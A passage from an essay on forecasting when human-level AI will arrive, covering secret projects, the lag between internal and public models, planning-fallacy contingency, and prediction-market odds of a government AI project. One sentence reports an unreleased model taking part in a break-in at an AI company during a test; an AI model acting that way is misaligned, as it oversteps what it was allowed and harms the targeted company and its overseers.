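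The detection system worked well, despite 111 earlier false alarms. A weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific five days after the test, and within three weeks scientists had worked out roughly when the bomb exploded and that it contained plutonium. Detecting the finished bomb was much easier than judging how close the programme was to building one.

### What an AI project could hide

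Outsiders would have to detect a secret AI project by its inputs, because human-level AI, unlike a nuclear test, would not release radioactive dust. Power use is probably the easiest input to detect. The 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's project would need around 18.5 GW. Satellites can photograph construction on that scale, and suppliers would notice the orders for chips and electrical transformers.

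A smaller project would be much easier to hide. Repeating the training run for Grok 3, the largest known in early 2025, would take roughly 116,000 H100s running for 100 days. The chips would draw about 160 MW, less than 1% of what American data centres are likely to need in late 2027. The project could rent space in a commercial data centre, where outsiders would see the building but not what the chips were computing.

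Researchers who stop publishing can also be a clue to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Such silence is less informative in AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret. Restrictions on staff may be a better sign. Harris and Harris cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. But a government with no secret project might do the same to protect a successful company.

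Algorithms are the hardest part of a hidden project to detect. A method that got ten times as much out of every chip would be equivalent to about twenty months of growth in computing power at the recent rate, without changing the building or its electricity use. A forecaster can therefore estimate how many chips a hidden project has much more accurately than how well it uses them. Analysts can also explain away good physical evidence, as they did with the calcium shipments.

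### The gap between internal and public models

In a more ordinary form of secrecy, companies use new models themselves before the public can. They don't regularly disclose how long this gap is, but a few cases give some idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It announced results from its o3 model in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025. Anthropic's partners had Mythos in April 2026, about two months before the public could use the related Fable 5, and Anthropic's own staff must have had it earlier.

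These cases suggest a gap of two to seven months, but they include only models that reached the public in some form. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Nolan, OpenAI had never intended to release the model. The best internal models may therefore be further ahead than release dates suggest.

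If internal models stay three months ahead of public ones, they will reach human level three months earlier, so a forecaster who extrapolates from public models can correct for the gap by subtracting three months. A changing gap causes much larger errors because it distorts the apparent speed of progress.

Suppose the best internal models have improved steadily over the past year and will reach human level in 24 months. A forecaster sees only the public models and assumes they will keep improving at last year's rate.

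| Lead of internal models over the past year | Apparent speed of progress | Forecast from public models | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at 3 months | Normal | 27 months | 24 months |
| Grew from 3 to 9 months | Half of normal | 66 months | 24 months |
| Shrank from 9 to 3 months | One and a half times normal | 18 months | 24 months |

When internal models' lead over public ones grows by six months, the forecast is wrong by three and a half years. Release restrictions like those of 2026 could cause this kind of error if they lasted longer, because public progress would seem to slow while internal research continued. When officials lifted the restrictions, several models might come out close together, and progress would seem to speed up. Forecasters can avoid some of this error by dating each model from the end of its training, if known, rather than from its release.

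The correction also depends on how the milestone is defined. The Automated Coder milestone is reached once a leading company has such a system, even if no one else can use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a secret project could reach human-level AI years before that definition was met.

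## Setting a central estimate and adding years for the unknown

A forecaster can correct for secrecy, estimate the pace of research and allow for a merger of the leading developers, but the resulting date holds only if the calculation leaves out nothing important. Few forecasters believe theirs does, so they add contingency, meaning extra time or probability for delays outside their model. It is often a round number, such as two years added to a model's estimate of 2030. Two years is more than twice what merging the five leading American developers could save, so the extra time needs at least as much justification as the estimate of the merger's effect.

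### Why plans run late

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he guessed about two years for his own team. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

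Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. People planning a task imagine the steps they will take and give too little weight to how long such tasks usually take. They proposed starting from a reference class, a set of similar past projects, and only then adjusting for the details of the present one.

Estimates can still be too short when people imagine the worst case. Roger Buehler and colleagues reported in 1994 that psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses. The students had predicted 34 days on average, and 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

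Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected records of more than 16,000 of them, and only 8.5% finished both on time and on budget. Cost overruns depended heavily on the type of project, averaging 73% for information technology and 1% for solar power. In 2004 the British transport ministry adopted his method for correcting budgets. Railway planners who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40% to their estimate, and those who wanted an 80% chance had to add 57%. The size of the addition was therefore based on past overruns and a stated tolerance for risk, a basis that most people lack when they add years to an AI forecast.

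Projects run late partly because small risks of delay add up. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will. A planner who expects every step to finish on time will therefore usually be wrong about the project, despite being right about most of the steps.

### Which past projects resemble human-level AI

It is unclear whether any of this applies to AI forecasts. The projects Flyvbjerg studied each had one owner, a specification and a schedule, whereas human-level AI arrives when the first of several competing teams builds it. Most of its forecasters are also not on those teams, and Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will.

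This fits Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, in which company heads gave slightly too early dates for their own plans and most outsiders gave dates that were too late. That is a reason to add time to a chief executive's date, and it may be a reason to subtract some from an outside panel's.

The narrowest reference class is the forecaster's own record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They therefore stretched the scenario's final stage, between full automation of coding and superintelligence, so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. This is a good way to decide how many years to add because anyone can check it. But the record covered less than a year, and by the summer newer data had already raised the 65% estimate.

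### Shifting, widening and mixing

Contingency can change a forecast in different ways, and the choice matters most to people who need to prepare for an early date. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster expects human-level AI in 4 years, as a median, with a 90th percentile of 10 years. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fits both numbers and has a long late tail. It gives the probability of arrival within t years as:

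P(t) = Φ(ln(t / 4) / 0.715)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The spread, 0.715, is ln(10 / 4) divided by 1.282, the value of z below which 90% of the curve lies.

The forecaster could now shift every date by the same amount. Alternatively, she could widen the spread without moving the median, or mix in a scenario in which the model is wrong. For the mixture, suppose she sees a 25% chance of an unforeseen obstacle that doubles the wait. The probability becomes:

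P(t) = 0.75 × Φ(ln(t / 4) / 0.715) + 0.25 × Φ(ln(t / 8) / 0.715)

The new median is 4.7 years, because by then the first part contributes 44 percentage points and the obstacle part nearly 6, for a total of 50. The table compares this forecast with a shift that gives the same median and a widening that gives the same 90th percentile.

| Contingency | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival by December 2028 |
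|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 years | 4.0 years | 10.0 years | 17% |
| Shift every date by 0.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 10.7 years | 6% |
| Widen the spread | 1.2 years | 4.0 years | 13.0 years | 23% |
| Mix in the obstacle | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 13.0 years | 13% |

The shift and the mixture both have a median of 4.7 years, but the mixture gives more than twice the probability of arrival within two years. A government told only the median would not know which forecast it had received.

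Shifting the whole forecast later makes sense when the model leaves out a step of known length. For example, if a model dates the end of training but the milestone requires a public release, the forecaster should add the few months between them to every case. Shifting makes little sense for an unknown obstacle, because the obstacle may not exist. Widening the range makes sense when the forecaster doubts the inputs but can't tell which way they are wrong. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that people whose forecasts move later may also become less certain, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

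Mixing is usually the most honest way to account for a particular worry, because the forecaster must state how likely it is and how much delay it would cause. It also shows why a serious obstacle adds less to the median than people expect. The obstacle adds 4 years to the median if it is certain to occur, but only 0.7 years if it has a 25% chance of occurring. At that 25% chance, the mean rises more, from 5.2 to 6.5 years.

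If the forecaster instead gave a 10% chance that her whole approach was mistaken and human-level AI was more than twenty years away, the median would rise only from 4.0 to 4.4 years. The 90th percentile, however, would rise from 10 years to more than 20.

### How one group of forecasters adjusted its models

The AI Futures Project has documented the years it adds for the unknown better than most forecasters, partly because its members publish their models' dates next to their own. In April 2025 they forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. Their *Timelines Forecast* gives the results of two models, one based on the length of tasks AI can do and the other on benchmarks and the gaps between benchmarks and real work. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives the adjusted dates, which were also meant to allow for geopolitics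 and the economy.

| Forecaster | Models' medians | Adjusted median | Adjusted 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch | 2032 (benchmarks only) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that people working within a model find it hard to consider every factor. Both groups therefore put significant probability on something outside their models greatly delaying superhuman coders.

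Lifland's caution looked wise within about two months, when a critic found mistakes in the models. The corrected versions gave him medians of 2029 and 2030, two years later than before. That shift equalled most of the extra time he had allowed for unknown errors. He evidently leaned towards seeing the mistakes as a sign that more remained, rather than as the ones he had been allowing for, because his median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025.

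By August 2026, Lifland thought he had been right to add years to the model's forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) recall that the earlier model had forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, while Lifland had forecast 2030, which now seemed to him closer to correct. He still lengthened the newer model's forecasts to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested it more thoroughly. The newer model also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, and he guessed that modelling data properly would make the forecasts slightly later.

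Brendan Halstead, making his first forecast with the group, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would get roughly the same numbers by giving a weight of between 11% and 14% to a world in which the Automated Coder does not arrive before 2035, and the remaining weight to the model's forecast.

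Daniel Kokotajlo barely changed the model's date, moving it one month earlier and becoming slightly more confident in it. He did so because three ways of estimating the date, using coding speed-up, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave nearly the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he guessed inputs for all three methods and all three feed into the same simulation, so a mistake in that simulation would affect every estimate.

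| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians lie within 26 months of one another, while the 90th percentiles span forty years. Most of the disagreement is about how much to allow for what the model leaves out.

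None of these dates allows for a political slowdown. In August the three decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. They admitted that their earlier documents had implied an allowance for other delays, although they had not thought much about it and some of them had assumed no such delays. Using their dates as predictions would require adding political delay separately.

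### The odds of a project

The other adjustment is for a project that might bring the date forward, but there is very little evidence on how likely one is. Berg and Ho estimated the size of such a project but did not predict that one would happen.

The longest-running public forecast is Anthony's (2020) question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In July 2025 the median launch date was June 27, 2027, and users gave a 12% chance that no project would start before 2050. By late October the median had slipped to November 22, 2027. In mid-2026 it was February 19, 2028, with a 25% chance of a launch by July 10, 2026 and a 75% chance by July 2033. In about a year, the median had moved almost eight months later.

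These numbers come from few people. The question had 86 forecasters in July 2025 and 91 a year later, compared with about 1,900 who had forecast the date of the first general AI system. Some of the 91 may not have looked at their answers for years.

The mid-2026 forecast also needs a correction, because no project had started by early December. Linear interpolation between the forecast's quartiles implies about a 31% chance of a start by then. Excluding those earlier dates and rescaling the remaining probabilities moves the median to about mid-2031 and leaves roughly a 46% chance of a launch by the end of 2030.

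Metaculus users expect the first general AI system in November 2030, nearly three years after their median date for the launch of a project. They gave only an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project, and an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit company. Different people answered each question, so the answers may be inconsistent, but they suggest that many forecasters imagine a project that funds or assists companies without taking them over, which would save less time than a merger.

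Prediction markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, are even thinner. In April 2026, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* gave a 42% chance by 2027 and 77% by 2030, but only seven people had traded on it. The market required a single public investment of $10 billion or an equivalent step, such as nationalising a large laboratory. Spending the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP today would come to more than ten times $10 billion a year. One trader bought a few shares after noticing how low the threshold was. The Genesis Mission still would not count, because its money is spread over hundreds of projects.

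At the other extreme, Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* required a project run mainly for national security, with at least 200 researchers at a secure site and a trillion dollars spent on computing. In January 2025 it stood at 35%, with 42 traders, which was surely too high. One trader complained that the conditions were very demanding, and another that a secret project would make a "no" hard to accept.

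Recent American policy does little to support the higher odds. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it reportedly has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The government would need much stronger powers to merge the leading developers against their will.

It is therefore reasonable, and perhaps generous, to try a 20% chance that a project will pool the leading developers' chips in time to matter. That figure follows from the corrected Metaculus odds of 46% if about two in five such projects would involve a real merger.

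### Adding the project to the forecast

Suppose such a project would bring human-level AI forward by one year, slightly more than the most that merging the five developers could save. If F(t) is the probability of arrival within t years after allowing for the obstacle, the forecast becomes:

P(t) = 0.8 × F(t) + 0.2 × F(t + 1)

The median falls by about two months, from 4.7 years to 4.5. Without a project, human-level AI has a 48% chance of arriving by June 2031 and about a 10% chance of arriving in the year after that. The project has a one in five chance of moving an arrival in that later year forward to June 2031 or earlier, which adds 2 percentage points to the 48% and makes June 2031 the median.

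The next table varies both probabilities.

| Chance of the obstacle | Median with no project | With a 20% chance of a project | With a 50% chance | With a certain project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 years | 3.8 years | 3.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 25% | 4.7 years | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 5.7 years | 5.5 years | 5.2 years | 4.7 years |

Across this range, the obstacle changes the estimate more than the project does. Raising the obstacle's probability from 25% to 50% adds almost a year, whereas raising the project's from 20% to 50% subtracts less than four months. Whatever the chance of the obstacle, the project subtracts about one year multiplied by its own probability. A forecaster who is sure that a merger is coming should therefore subtract the whole year, but one who thinks it possible should subtract only a couple of months.

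The project would matter more if it saved more time or removed the unforeseen obstacle itself. A 20% chance of saving three years, which might be realistic if private investment were about to stall, would bring the median forward by five and a half months. If the obstacle were a collapse in investors' confidence, a government project could remove it by continuing to pay for chips. A project that was certain to launch and also removed the obstacle would cut the median from 4.7 years to 3.0 and the 90th percentile from 13 years to 9, compared with 3.7 and 12 if it only saved a year. With a 20% chance of launch, it would bring the median forward by about four months instead of two.

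A project would barely change very early forecasts. If it started in February 2028, the original Metaculus median, and took a year to organise, it would begin to help in early 2029. Even in the worked example, there is a 16% chance that human-level AI would exist by then. Someone whose median is the end of 2028 would have no reason to move it.

Political delay could push the date back slightly more than the project would bring it forward. In the forecast with the obstacle but no project, a 20% chance that regulation or an agreement delays development by one year would move the median about two and a half months later. Such a delay seems at least as likely as a merger, after a year in which leading companies asked for slower development and one of them postponed a training run. A forecast that includes only the project would therefore be too early.

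### Arguments against extra years

Adding years for unknown delays can count the same delay twice. A trend measured over the past five years already reflects chip shortages, failed training runs and badly managed teams. Halstead considered whether AI's unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment might hold back automated coding, and concluded that the trend in coding speed-up should already include these problems, because they have made AI less useful to programmers all along. He still kept some allowance for them, since they could limit progress more if AI's technical skills improved faster than its reliability. Forecasters should add time for a delay of this kind only if they expect it to be worse in future than it was during the period the trend covers.

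Adding years to someone else's forecast can count the same delay twice. Adding a year for political delays is reasonable for the AI Futures dates but dubious for a Metaculus median, which presumably already includes them.

Unknowns can also bring the date forward, as they apparently did in 2026. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures forecasters to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%, according to Lifland and colleagues. They now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they are right, the 2025 model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder was too late, and the years Lifland added for unknowns made the error bigger.

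Tadepalli (2026) disputes that reading in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He suspects that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. He also doubts that AI helps them as much as he had previously assumed. If it made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that having frontier AI instead of an older model was worth 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

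Tadepalli's other point, which matters more for setting contingency, is that METR's evidence concerns AI's ability to automate AI research, not how much longer AI would need to match experts in fields where data are harder to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. In November, a forecaster could reasonably have removed the extra time before an Automated Coder and kept the extra time between that milestone and human-level AI.

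The best reply to the objection is to allow for unknowns that could shorten the forecast as well as those that could lengthen it. Halstead did this for the period between an Automated Coder and TED-AI. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up chip design and production, so he gave each simulation an upper limit on that period, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Since real research has more steps than the model does, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. The numbers are guesses, but he gave a reason for each, and readers who disagree can see what to change.

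In the worked example, suppose there is a 25% chance that something doubles the wait and a 25% chance that something halves it. The median returns to 4.0 years, so uncertainty about the future is not enough reason to add time to a central estimate. The 90th percentile still rises from 10 years to about 12, and the mean from 5.2 to 5.8, because doubling a four-year wait adds four years while halving it saves only two. To justify a later median, the forecaster has to argue that delays are more likely than shortcuts, or proportionally larger.

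Adding a round number of years makes that argument easy to avoid. One way to examine "plus two years" is to work out the belief it implies. In the example, moving the median from 4 years to 6 requires a 58% chance of an obstacle that doubles the wait. Someone who believes that should expect the obstacle and be able to say something about it. Adding one year requires a 33% chance, which is easier to defend for a model that has already needed several corrections. A forecaster can write the probability down and call it rough, which answers the fair objection that a precise number would be false precision.

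Even when the extra years are well justified, a forecast given as a single date can mislead. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) in November 2025 explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, because many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction. A single date is still useful for comparing forecasters and noticing when one changes their mind, so it is best published with a 10th and a 90th percentile.

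People who act on a forecast need those percentiles more than the median. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad unless it works whether superintelligence comes in 2027 or later. Adding years to a central estimate doesn't help people plan for either case, and it may persuade some of them that the early one is safe to ignore.

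### A checklist for "central estimate plus some years"

- Find out which milestone the date refers to and whether it is a median, a mean or a most likely year.
- Ask what the original model assumed about politics. If it assumed the fastest feasible pace, the extra years may have to cover regulation as well as technical surprises.
- Each reason for delay should come with a probability and a length. If the forecaster offers only a total, work out what chance of a doubled wait would produce it.
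- Check whether the trend behind the forecast already includes the delay, and whether the forecaster has since corrected the error that the extra time was for.
- Look for shortcuts that the forecaster considered. A list that contains only delays is probably incomplete.
- See what happened to the chance of arrival in the next two years. If it nearly vanished, the forecaster has shifted every date and should explain why an early arrival became so unlikely.
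- If the forecast subtracts time for a government project, multiply the saving by the chance that the project happens, and make sure it could start before the date it is supposed to change.
- Compare the forecaster's earlier dates with what happened, including the dates before any padding.
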